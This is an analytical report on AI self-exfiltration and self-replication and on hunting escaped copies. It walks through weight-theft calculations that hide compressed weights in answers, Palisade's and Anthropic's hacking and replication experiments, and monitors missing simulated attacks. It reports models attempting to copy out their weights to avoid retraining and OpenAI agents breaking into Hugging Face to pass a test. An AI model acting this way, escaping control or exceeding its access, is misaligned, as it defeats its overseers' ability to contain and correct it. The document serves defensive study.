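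Together with memory wipes, the taps could narrow Barnett's gap considerably. If the taps had been in place since the first day of training, and every machine in the building passed a simultaneous wipe at the end, an inspector would have good evidence that no copy was left inside and that none had gone out over the wires. This can't help with any model that exists today, because its weights were created before the taps were installed. A model in public use also runs in many data centers, and each would need the same equipment.

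People can carry drives out of a building too, so Cankaya's plan includes guards, sensors and records of everyone who enters. Each side also has to trust the equipment. A manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope, and nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, with very limited success. In Cankaya's plan, each side runs the checks on its own computers and the two compare results, so neither has to rely on a shared chip. He presents the plan as a working draft and asks experts to find its mistakes. He leaves open what the two sides should do when a check fails, since the cause could be cheating or a faulty cable.

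In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check what a country does with its AI chips. The three technical methods are security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The three human methods are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. They expect that a state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them, but that the human methods could give some assurance with relatively little preparation.

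However, Baker and colleagues designed the scheme for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and a secret copy of a deleted model could be stored on a drive without using any chips. They also treat finding hidden data centers as a separate problem from monitoring known ones, and a drive is far smaller than a data center and so easier to hide. Whistleblower programs would also be less useful, because their value depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A secret training run would need a large staff, while one engineer could hide a drive alone.

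### Training the model again

Even if a developer deletes every copy of a model's weights and proves it, the data and the rest of the training recipe remain, so anyone with enough compute can use them to train a similar model. The FTC's orders dealt with this partly by requiring companies to delete the data too. Deleting the data makes sense for a face recognition model built on one app's photos, but a large language model learns mostly from text that other developers can also collect.

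Retraining also becomes cheaper as researchers find more efficient methods. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a developer deletes a model that cost $100 million in compute to train. Two years later, at constant chip prices, the compute to train an equally capable model would cost about $11 million if the yearly factor is 3, and about $28,000 if it is 60. The range is so wide that nobody can say with much confidence how long a deletion would keep the ability out of reach.

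A government might still use a two-year delay to prepare defenses, or a developer might use it to learn how to train the next version without the dangerous behavior. Keeping the ability from returning after that would require restricting training for everyone who could afford it. Barnett favors imposing those restrictions before a dangerous model exists, when inspectors can look for large clusters of chips instead of a file.

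## How an AI system could copy itself out of its owner's control

A developer can delete only the copies it can reach. If a model has set itself up on someone else's server, that copy will keep running even if the developer destroys every drive it owns. *Exfiltration* means moving a model's weights out of its owner's control without permission, and *self-exfiltration* means that the model does this itself. *Self-replication* means that a system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help.

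To escape its owner's control, a model has to do more than a soldier who walks out of his barracks. It has to get access to its weights, move them, obtain compute, start the copy and keep it running. Current models are much better at some of these tasks than at others.

### From the weights to a running copy

Imagine that a company owns an agent that writes software for it and runs on a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. The agent's tools and weights are on different computers, so to reach the weights it has to get into a machine it doesn't normally use.

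The agent then has to send 671 gigabytes to a computer outside the company before anyone stops the transfer. That computer needs enough memory to run the model, usually eight H200 chips. The agent could rent such a computer if it had money and an account, or break into one whose owner wouldn't notice that the chips are busy.

Starting the copy requires software that runs the model, settings that suit the chips, and a harness with instructions. Without a harness, the copy would do nothing until someone sent it a question. The copy then has to keep running for weeks, which means paying rent on the computers, restarting after crashes and not attracting attention.

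If a model has a 50 percent chance of completing each of the five stages, independently of the others, it completes all five in about 3 percent of attempts (0.5^5). At 90 percent per stage, it completes all five in about 59 percent. A moderate improvement at each stage can therefore turn a model that almost never succeeds into one that succeeds more often than not.

Some systems can skip stages. An open model doesn't have to smuggle out its weights, because anyone can download them. An agent that consists of a few text files and uses a company's model over the internet has no weights to move.

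### How long the weights take to move

Network speeds are measured in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so a one-terabyte file is 8 × 10^12 bits. At one gigabit per second (10^9 bits per second), the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At ten megabits per second (10^7 bits per second), it takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days.

Data centers often have connections of 100 gigabits per second or more, which could move the same file in under two minutes. The size of the weights protects them only if the developer deliberately limits outbound bandwidth. Even nine days is not very long, given that OpenAI took about a week after the peak of the Hugging Face attack to trace the attack to its own agents. Still, *Personality Self-Replicators* lists the size of weight files among the reasons self-exfiltration is hard for current models.

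A limit on outgoing traffic, or *egress limit*, caps how much data can leave a data center. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than that, however clever the attack. The developer only has to measure outgoing data, without foreseeing how a thief will get in.

Any limit on a service's outgoing data must leave room for its customers' answers. Ten pages of text is about 30 kilobytes, so a service that sends that much to each of 100 million people every day sends 3 terabytes a day. A large model could fit into a day or two of that traffic. A popular service therefore also has to check that its outgoing data really are answers, which means a thief has to hide pieces of the weights inside them.

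An unreleased model is much easier to protect this way. If 1,000 employees each receive a hundred times as much text, the total is 3 gigabytes a day. Copying out a 3.6-terabyte model would take 1,200 days, even if it used the whole allowance.

Text also compresses better than weights do, so a developer can compress the answers and set the limit lower. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests going further with the most capable models. They would only answer questions from a weaker model, within a strict bit limit, and the weaker model would write the full text for the customer.

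### How compression weakens the limit

A thief can also compress the weights. Developers compress models to make them run fast, usually shrinking them by a factor of two to four. A thief's compressed file doesn't need to run, because he can repair the damage afterwards with some further training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much smaller this lets the file get in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

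They estimate the length of a theft in days as

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s),

where M is the size of the model in bits and c is the fraction of that size left after compression. E is the number of bits a user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. For a model about the size of GPT-4, they take M as 2.88 × 10^13 bits (3.6 terabytes), N as at most 200,000 and s as at most 0.1. With those upper limits, the formula gives these times:

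| What each user receives in a day | Uncompressed weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The text, the image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

If the developer has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the theft each day, a thief who hides the data only in text succeeds about 0.2 percent of the time without compression and 83 percent of the time with it. Pictures and sound matter about as much as compression, since they give the thief far more room to hide data.

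The 32-fold figure is optimistic for the thief. It leaves half a bit for each weight instead of the usual 16. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, to 0.58 bits per weight and retrained it on a billion tokens. Its score on a standard multiple-choice exam fell from 56.5 to 48.4 percent, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. At 1.15 bits per weight it scored 54.9 percent, so compression of about 14-fold did little harm. A model almost five times as large lost more, falling from 70.5 to 61.2 percent at 2.26 bits per weight, though it got much less retraining.

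Larger models may be easier to compress. When Brown and colleagues compressed Llama-3-70B 160-fold, the recovered weights stayed close to the originals, but they did not test whether the resulting model still performed well at any task. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a frontier model would still work after this much compression.

The calculation is also for a human thief who has broken into the server and runs a large network of fake accounts. A model trying to escape by itself would need something on the outside to collect and reassemble the pieces and pay for the retraining. It might have to set this up first, which would give the developer another chance to notice.

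Brown and colleagues tried several defenses. Training a model to be harder to compress raised the thief's costs by only 3 to 10 percent. Adding a hidden mark to the weights took few resources, and the mark survived some further training, but it only helps identify a copy after it has been stolen.

### Encryption tied to particular chips

A developer can also make a stolen copy of the weights useless by storing them encrypted and making the key available only inside particular chips, after those chips have checked that they are running approved software. Someone who copies the file then gets what looks like random data and can't run the model on their own machines.

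The chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, so an intruder who takes control of the approved software may still be able to read them. Some Nvidia chips can cryptographically verify their software when they start. Brown and colleagues call this promising, but not every server has it and it may have limitations. Their calculation assumes that the thief already has the unencrypted weights, so it applies after this protection has failed.

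Neither measure stops a model from starting an unauthorized instance on the developer's own chips, since the weights don't have to leave the site. The developer could switch off that instance after finding it.

### Testing the skills one by one

The UK AI Security Institute built the best-known early test of these skills, RepliBench, which Black, Stickland and colleagues published in 2025. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, replicating onto compute, and persisting there for long periods. The researchers tested five frontier models and concluded that none was a credible threat, but that the models could do many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly.

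Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models, had a success rate above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts worked. This scoring is generous, because a failed attempt at a real escape might alert somebody. RepliBench also scored the tasks separately, so no model had to carry out a whole escape in one run.

### Palisade's end-to-end test

A year later, the research group Palisade tested the stages together. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a server and told it to break into a second one, which ran a website with a security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, get the login details, copy over a model with its harness and instructions, and start it. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

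Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba with 27 billion weights, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse the task, or 33 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 such runs, or 81 percent. If refusals count as failures, the success rates are 27 and 72 percent.

These two results measure slightly different things. Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights, but Opus 4.6 couldn't, because Anthropic keeps them and the agent was using the model over the internet. Air and colleagues therefore had it copy the weights of a larger Qwen model, a file of about 119 gigabytes that they had placed on the first server. This showed that Opus 4.6 could install a model on a hacked machine, but not that it could get its own weights out of Anthropic.

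The runs failed at different points:

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took control of the server | Copied the weights | Started the software | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 |

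Opus 4 broke into the server every time but produced a working copy only twice. The later models got better at moving a large file and getting the software to run, which system administrators do routinely. Developers want their models to be good at that work, so they can't easily avoid teaching them this part of self-replication.

Air and colleagues also let copies make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and later copies spread to Finland and then India, exploiting a different flaw each time. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, after which the researchers stopped it. In separate tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19 percent on the first server, 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third.

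A population of copies grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one working successor before someone shuts it down. At a success rate of 33 percent, that takes more than three attempts per copy. At 6 percent, it takes about 17. Each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy has time for that many attempts, but each attempt needs a server that has the right chips and that the model can break into.

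Air and colleagues acknowledge that those servers are the weakest point of the study. Each website had one simple flaw and none of the protections a company would normally add. Each website also held login details for the whole machine, which real websites rarely do. The instructions gave the agent the address of its target. Outside the experiment, it would have to find servers with suitable chips by itself, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle.

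A copy could also rent its hardware. Qwen3.6-27B needs one A100 chip, which Air and colleagues estimate rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Running continuously would cost the copy roughly $700 to $1,400 a month, and the test did not cover whether it could get that money.

In some runs the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first server, though nobody had suggested this. A limit on outgoing traffic can't stop a model from copying itself if its weights are already on a public website, because the new machine can download them from there.

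### An AI worm on ordinary computers

A *worm* is malicious software that spreads between computers without anyone directing it or clicking on anything. University of Toronto researchers released an AI-driven worm into a simulated company network, where it exploited nearly three-quarters of the network in a week (Goldman, 2026, *A new AI-powered computer worm*). The worm used a language model that runs on a single graphics chip.

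Individual agents often failed, as they did in Palisade's test. But *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) found that the group was resilient, because other copies kept returning to a difficult machine until one got in. A modest success rate is less reassuring when many copies can keep trying and the worm loses at most one copy with each failure.

### Anthropic's experiments with TV boxes

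All of this still needs a server, or at least a powerful graphics chip. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a model could copy itself using only household devices. They work for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models.

In one of two main experiments, researchers ran Gemma 4, an open Google model with 26 billion weights, across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). No single box could hold the model, so each ran a small piece of it.

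The model ran across the boxes, but at only 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. The boxes together could write about 34,000 tokens a day, so a hacking attempt that needs 100,000 tokens would take about three days. Unplugging one box would also break the model, unless the others stored spare copies of its pieces.

The other experiment tested whether an AI worm could spread between devices. Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud computers to imitate Android devices and started the worm on one of them. It had to find the others, copy itself to each and get a language model working there. GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Z.ai published in June, reached all eight in four of five trials. It was the only open model they tested that completed every step.

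GLM-5.2's weights take up 1.51 terabytes, so the model can hardly have been running on devices like these. It must have directed the worm from bigger machines elsewhere, while the worm installed something much smaller. Neither experiment produced a model that both spread across cheap devices and ran on them, because the model on the TV boxes couldn't manage the whole process and GLM-5.2 needed a data center.

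Zhou and Freeman expect the gap to close soon. Models with up to 30 billion weights can already do many of the steps separately but make mistakes when combining them. A 9-billion-weight model got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. The weights stayed the same, so the improvement came from the notes alone.

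Zhou and Freeman predict that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026, and that small self-replicating models may be possible soon after. They expect a worm built on such a model to spread slowly, taking days to double the number of infected devices. If that number doubled every three days and the worm never ran out of vulnerable devices, one infected device would become a million in about two months.

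### What the critics objected to

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, called the spreading test "engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, he pointed out that the researchers had launched the AI programs with their own software, told them to spread, and deliberately left the machines open without a password. Even then, he wrote, the experiment did not show what its headline claimed.

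The missing password is the most serious of these problems, because breaking in is a large part of what a worm has to do and this test removed that step. Zhou and Freeman also say that the open port makes their results an upper bound. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) likewise described the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. Many cheap gadgets are badly protected, so assuming no password isn't absurd, but the test didn't measure how many of them a model could enter.

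The instruction to spread matters less, because a test of whether a model can replicate has to ask it to. A criminal who releases a worm would also give it that instruction.

The two sides disagree less about the headline claim than it seems. Zhou and Freeman write that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator", and in their title they say only that models "may be" capable of replicating. They disagree with Kurtzer about how much we can infer about the near future from a set of partly successful steps. Palisade's table gives some support to Anthropic's side, since the figure rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months. But a small model that matches GLM-5.2 in a test without passwords would still have to get past passwords outside the test.

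Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, ran a Google model with a billion weights at home on a cheap computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. It wrote about 13 tokens per second, over 30 times as fast as the TV boxes. He gave it a list of three devices to control and told it to refuse anything else, but it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list. The version with 4 billion weights would have left too little memory for the computer's normal job.

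Saxton's test was six prompts on one evening, so it is anecdotal, but it fits Anthropic's results quite well. A model that fits on one cheap device is fast but unreliable, while a better model needs several devices and runs very slowly.

Another objection, made by Bonifacic (2026) in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, is that the threat is less novel than it seems. Ordinary worms have spread across the internet since 1988, and they are far smaller and faster than anything that carries a language model. But they fail on devices their makers had never seen. According to Zhou and Freeman, the new part is that an AI worm could work out how to use such devices.

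### Being able to escape and trying to

All of these experiments measured whether a model can replicate when someone tells it to. There is less evidence about whether a model would try to do so without being told.

AI models have tried to copy themselves under particular conditions. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When the model was then given an apparent opportunity to copy out its weights, it tried to do so in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition. In another study, over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a computing cluster and the task put them under pressure.

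Researchers had designed these situations to bring out the behavior. The UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, according to Air and colleagues, although the models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. In Palisade's study, the larger Qwen model refused 77 of 124 attempts on the first server but none of 114 on the second. These refusals offer little reassurance, since they seem to depend heavily on how someone presents the task.

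A model might also copy itself even if it doesn't care about survival. An agent with a long task might be switched off before it finishes, and a copy elsewhere could complete the work. The July agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face to pass a test, and an agent could move its weights for an equally ordinary reason. This reason would not apply to an agent with an indexical goal, which requires the agent to do the job itself.

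### Open models and models in custody

Whether a small open model tends to spread on its own hardly matters, because anyone can download it, train away its refusals and tell it to spread. One person who wants a worm is enough. The model also doesn't have to escape, since its weights are public, and a single rented chip may be enough to run it. The remaining protections are that these models are not yet very good at breaking into well-defended machines and that suitable machines are hard to find.

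A frontier model has the skill to copy itself but lacks the access. It would have to aim to leave, or follow someone who wanted it to, and then get past the developer's security. Nolan reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion weights. At one byte each, 5 trillion weights take up 5 terabytes, which would take 11 hours to move at one gigabit per second and 46 days at ten megabits per second. The copy would then need at least five servers with eight H200 chips each, and almost all owners of such servers would notice someone else using them.

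Companies have given self-replication less weight in their formal policies over time, even as models have improved on tests of the skills it requires. Anthropic's safety policy originally required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. According to Air and colleagues, the company downgraded this capability to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved self-replication to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

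A frontier model might also get around the problem of its own size by setting up a smaller model to continue its work. In Palisade's test, Opus 4.6 couldn't reach its own weights, but it installed a Qwen model on a stranger's server in most of its runs. An agent that prioritized finishing a project over its own survival could leave an open model behind with its notes and instructions. That model would be less capable than the original, but it would keep working even if the original's developer deleted every copy of the original's weights.

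## Finding and stopping copies that have escaped

A copy of an AI model on a stranger's server can set up a second copy, and both can then do the same. If the authorities find 999 copies and miss one, they may have to start again within weeks. A ruler who rounds up a corps of guards doesn't face this problem when one man slips away, because the fugitive may recruit others but can't turn himself into a thousand trained guardsmen.

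### Growth against removal

A hunt for escaped copies succeeds or fails mostly on two speeds: how fast the copies multiply and how fast the hunters remove them. In the simplest model, *N* is the number of running copies, *r* is the daily rate at which they produce new ones, and *k* is the daily rate at which hunters remove them:

dN/dt = (r − k) × N, which gives N(t) = N(0) × e^((r − k)t).

Nobody has measured *r* for a real escape. Zhou and Freeman expected a worm built on a small AI model to take days to double, so suppose it takes three. Then *r* is ln 2 / 3, or about 0.231. Hunters who remove 20 percent of the copies every day have a *k* of −ln 0.8, or about 0.223, so they only roughly hold the number level. Starting from 1,000 copies, the model gives these results:

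| Share of copies removed each day | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|
| None | 1,024,000 |
| 10% | 43,400 |
| 20% | 1,270 |
| 30% | 23 |
| 40% | Fewer than one, on average |

The hunters who remove 30 percent a day have only 23 copies left after a month, but if they stop then, the number is back at 1,000 in about 16 days. Even a single survivor that nobody is hunting doubles ten times in 30 days, which makes 1,024 copies if it can find enough machines.

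Slow detection also makes escaped copies harder to contain, because a population that doubles every three days grows fivefold in a week. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face roamed the internet unchecked for four days. Nobody has reported that they copied their weights, but a population growing at that rate would have increased 2.5-fold in that time.

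OpenAI has since changed its procedure. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that an AI monitor now alerts staff, who are supposed to pause the suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and reliably caught only 8. People searching for an escaped system therefore can't count on starting while there is only one copy.

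### Where the model goes wrong

The model is too pessimistic about a lone survivor, which can crash or lose its server before it reproduces. If copies multiply and disappear at random and independently, one survivor's line eventually dies out with probability *k*/*r* (as long as *k* is smaller than *r*). At 10 percent removal a day, that probability is 46 percent. With ten survivors, the chance that all ten lines die out is about 0.04 percent, so it matters a lot whether the hunters missed one copy or ten.

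Escaped copies can spread only while there are machines left to run them. If all the copies depend on the same software flaw, one patch may stop them all from spreading further, which pursuing soldiers one by one could not do.

In other ways the model is too optimistic. It treats *k* as constant, but hunters find the easy copies first. The last ones will tend to be on neglected machines whose owners don't answer emails. *N* also counts only running copies. A file of weights on a switched-off drive sends no traffic and uses no power, so hunters have nothing to detect until someone or something runs it. Three days may also be too long a doubling time. Replication took under an hour in Palisade's tests, though on servers the researchers had prepared.

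### Conficker, a worm that outlived its owners

Self-spreading malware is the nearest precedent and gives some idea of *k* in practice. Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers, first appeared in November 2008, just after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. In January 2009, a third of all machines still lacked the patch. By then the worm's creators had released a version that also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords.

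The infected computers formed a *botnet*, a network of machines that criminals control remotely. Every day, each machine tried to contact 250 new web domains whose names it calculated from a formula. The criminals could send out new instructions by registering any one of the 250, so defenders had to block all of them every day. The Conficker Working Group, an alliance of companies and researchers formed in late January 2009, mostly managed this. But it made small errors twice in March, which let the criminals reach part of the botnet and install a version that generated 50,000 domains a day and could pass updates directly between infected machines.

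The owners of one botnet used it to sell fake antivirus software, which close to a million people bought at $50 to $100 each. Police arrested several people in 2011. The owners had abandoned the botnet by then, but the infections remained.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, studied what happened next. The blocked domains led to servers that logged every machine that tried to connect, so the researchers could follow the infection for almost six years. The logs contain 223 million different internet addresses for 2009, far more than the number of infected machines, because many providers keep changing their customers' addresses. The researchers therefore compared hourly counts.

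They fitted a curve to each of 62 countries. It rises the way a population does when it is running out of room, and after a peak at time *t*ₚ with *H* infected machines, it falls as

bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − tₚ)).

Infections peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after the Working Group started blocking the domains. In the median country, they then fell by 37 percent a year (γ = 0.009 per week), compared with 23 percent in the slowest countries and over 50 percent in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected in 2014.

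A 37 percent yearly decline in infected machines is about 0.13 percent a day. If an escaped AI doubled every three days, people hunting it would have to remove copies more than 150 times as fast just to stop it growing. Several governments and industry groups had set up national centers to notify owners of infected machines and help them clean up, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that countries with these centers did better than others.

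People can probably do better than they did against Conficker, however. No one was controlling it any more, so internet providers may reasonably have thought that phoning each customer wasn't worthwhile. They may have been wrong, since up to 15 percent of the machines in a more dangerous botnet, GameoverZeus, also had Conficker, judging by internet addresses. A dangerous AI would get more attention, but the machines it ran on would still belong to strangers, many of whom would not know that anything was wrong.

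### Emotet, a botnet that police wiped out

Emotet was a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. In January 2021 an international police operation took over its servers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, investigators identified about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected since April 2020.

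Police did not have to visit any of the infected computers, because Emotet regularly updated itself from its operators' servers. They replaced the malware on those servers with their own file. The infected machines downloaded it as a normal update, and it cut them off from the criminals. On April 25 police used the same access to uninstall Emotet everywhere, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). In the model, that is a removal rate of nearly 100 percent in a day.

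Emotet returned on November 14, 2021, when the gang behind another botnet, TrickBot, installed a new version on computers it already controlled. BleepingComputer's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* quotes a security researcher, Vitali Kremez, who pointed out that after the takedown the criminals still had the program they used to build the malware. They could therefore start new infections even if none of the old ones had survived.

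Emotet regrew more slowly than the simple model predicts. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) found that the operators had control servers running in November but few infected machines until mid-January. By early March 2022 the researchers had counted about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries, still well below the old scale. The operation kept Emotet quiet for about ten months and much smaller for a period after that. This was a good result, though not the permanent one that had seemed likely after the mass uninstall.

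### What an AI copy would do differently

Against both botnets, defenders did best by capturing the channel between the infected machines and their operators. A Conficker machine that couldn't reach its operators did very little. An escaped AI copy with its own weights, instructions and tools doesn't need to contact anyone, so there may be no channel to capture. It is more like a guardsman who can also command, recruit and forge swords. If copies coordinated over a shared message board, as the July agents did, defenders could watch the board or take it over, but each copy could carry on without it.

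An AI copy may also adapt while people are chasing it. Emotet's programmers changed how it encrypted its traffic during the months it was offline. A capable model could rewrite its own harness within hours of noticing that defenders had begun to detect it. Different copies could make different changes, so a single patch or detection rule would stop fewer of them.

An escaped AI's great disadvantage in hiding is its size. The Conficker worm could run unnoticed on an office PC for six years because it used almost none of the machine's computing power. A large language model uses all of a very expensive machine, so the owner sees the power bill, the heat and the jobs that no longer run.

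### Cutting off the chips

An escaped AI can't copy chips, so a more realistic version of the growth model includes a ceiling, *K*, the number of copies that the available hardware can run:

dN/dt = r × N × (1 − N/K) − k × N.

If the removal rate *k* is smaller than the growth rate *r*, the number of copies settles at *K* × (1 − *k*/*r*), where *K* is the most copies the available hardware can run. With a three-day doubling time and 10 percent removal a day, that is about 54 percent of *K*. An AI that can find hardware for 10,000 copies would settle at about 5,400. If cloud companies and chip owners shut it out of everything except 50 neglected machines, it would settle at about 27, even if the hunters removed copies no faster than before.

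The size of the model largely decides how low anyone can push the ceiling. A copy here means one loaded set of weights, which can work on many tasks at once:

| Escaped model | Chips for one copy | Chips for 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model with 5 trillion weights | At least 40 H200s | At least 40,000 H200s |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 H200s | 8,000 H200s |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 A100 | 1,000 A100s |
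| A model with 1 billion weights | None; a cheap home computer is enough | None |

Cloud companies are the obvious place to start looking for escaped copies of large models, because they know which customers rent eight-chip servers, take payment from them, and can end a rental in minutes. An AI could use stolen identities and stolen money, but it would have to do so again every time a company closed an account. Even at $2 per chip per hour, the top of Palisade's estimate for the older A100, an eight-chip server costs almost $12,000 a month. At one server each, 1,000 copies of a model like DeepSeek-R1 would cost about $12 million a month, enough that the cloud company's sales staff would contact the customer.

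Tracking helps with chips outside the big clouds. Most AI computing power is in a few large data centers, and a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so governments could keep a fairly good record of new chips. Barnett recommends chips that work only if their location is verified, and favors renting cloud computing time to small customers instead of selling them hardware. Tracking could miss smuggled chips, which may not appear in any official record, and governments may refuse to let anyone inspect the chips in military data centers.

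A stronger version would require every chip to have permission to run. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed that AI chips stop working without an "operating license," according to Axios. Authorities could then let the licenses lapse on chips that an escaped model had taken over. Versions of the technology exist, but they would have to be much harder to bypass, and countries would have to agree to build them into all cutting-edge chips. Chips sold before then would keep working without a license.

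Network operators can do less, but they can act quickly. Lumen runs a large part of the internet's backbone, and its Black Lotus Labs discarded traffic to some of the new Emotet control servers. An operator could do the same to a server running an escaped model, once somebody had identified it. Operators could also look for unusual transfers, such as a terabyte of weights going to a machine that normally serves web pages. An AI that splits its weights across several sites has to send data between them for every word it writes, which makes it slow and easier to spot.

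These measures do little against the model in the last row of the table, because nobody licenses home computers or tracks old laptops, and the download is smaller than a film. Qwen3.6-27B is an intermediate case. It runs on a single A100, which is cheap enough to rent without attracting attention, and A100s are too common for anyone to watch them all. For the small models, defenders have to patch and clean machines one by one, as they did with Conficker.

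### RAND's study of extreme measures

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, examines three last resorts for when an AI has already spread around the world and hunting down copies is hopeless. It considers only an AI that threatens humanity or the survival of the US government, and only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. That excludes simpler responses such as cutting the power to one data center.

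A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out electronics below. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per meter, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a wire one centimeter long. But only about 100,000 square kilometers directly under the explosion would get more than three-quarters of that strength. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. There would also have to be time between explosions, because the atmosphere has to recover after each one.

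It is very uncertain whether a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would destroy the AI. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and large computing facilities may be among the better-shielded targets. The electricity grid is more vulnerable, so an attack might still cut off the AI's power, along with everyone else's. The attack would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear states, which might retaliate. If the AI survived on shielded machines or was restored from a backup, people would have destroyed the equipment they needed to fight it.

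**Shutting down the internet.** One way to do this is to attack the system that networks use to share routes for traffic. If the largest network companies all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable, but many of these companies are outside the United States. Another target is the domain name system, which turns web names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run its 13 root servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer thinks this may be the more feasible option. If those servers were shut down, most lookups would fail after about a day. However, an AI could store the numerical addresses and avoid the need for lookups.

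Physically cutting connections would be more robust but much harder. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private lines would remain.

All of these would do serious economic harm, since payments, public safety and industrial control systems rely on the internet. None of them would remove any copies. In the growth model, a shutdown lowers *r* because copies can't reach new machines. It probably also lowers *k*, because the hunters would have to find each other by radio and drive to the data centers.

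Another option is to send software after an escaped AI. "Digital vermin" would be programs that spread across computers and use up the processing power the AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would break into infected machines and delete the rogue copies. The hunter could have whole data centers to run on, while the rogue AI would have to find chips wherever it could. But a hunter under strict human control may be too weak to win, and giving it enough freedom to win may make it hard to control afterwards. Vermeer calls these tools highly speculative but thinks they are relatively more likely to work than the other two options.

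He puts no dollar figure on any of the three options. He concludes that existing technical tools probably can't reliably counter an AI that has spread worldwide, so governments should prevent that situation and plan with other countries beforehand. This seems right for the extreme case, but it doesn't apply to smaller escapes. The options fail mainly because they have to work everywhere at once, against an AI that can survive without human maintainers. If fifty copies of a large model were running in rented data centers, someone could probably stop them with phone calls and court orders.

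*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials advising the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

### Would escaped copies be weak?

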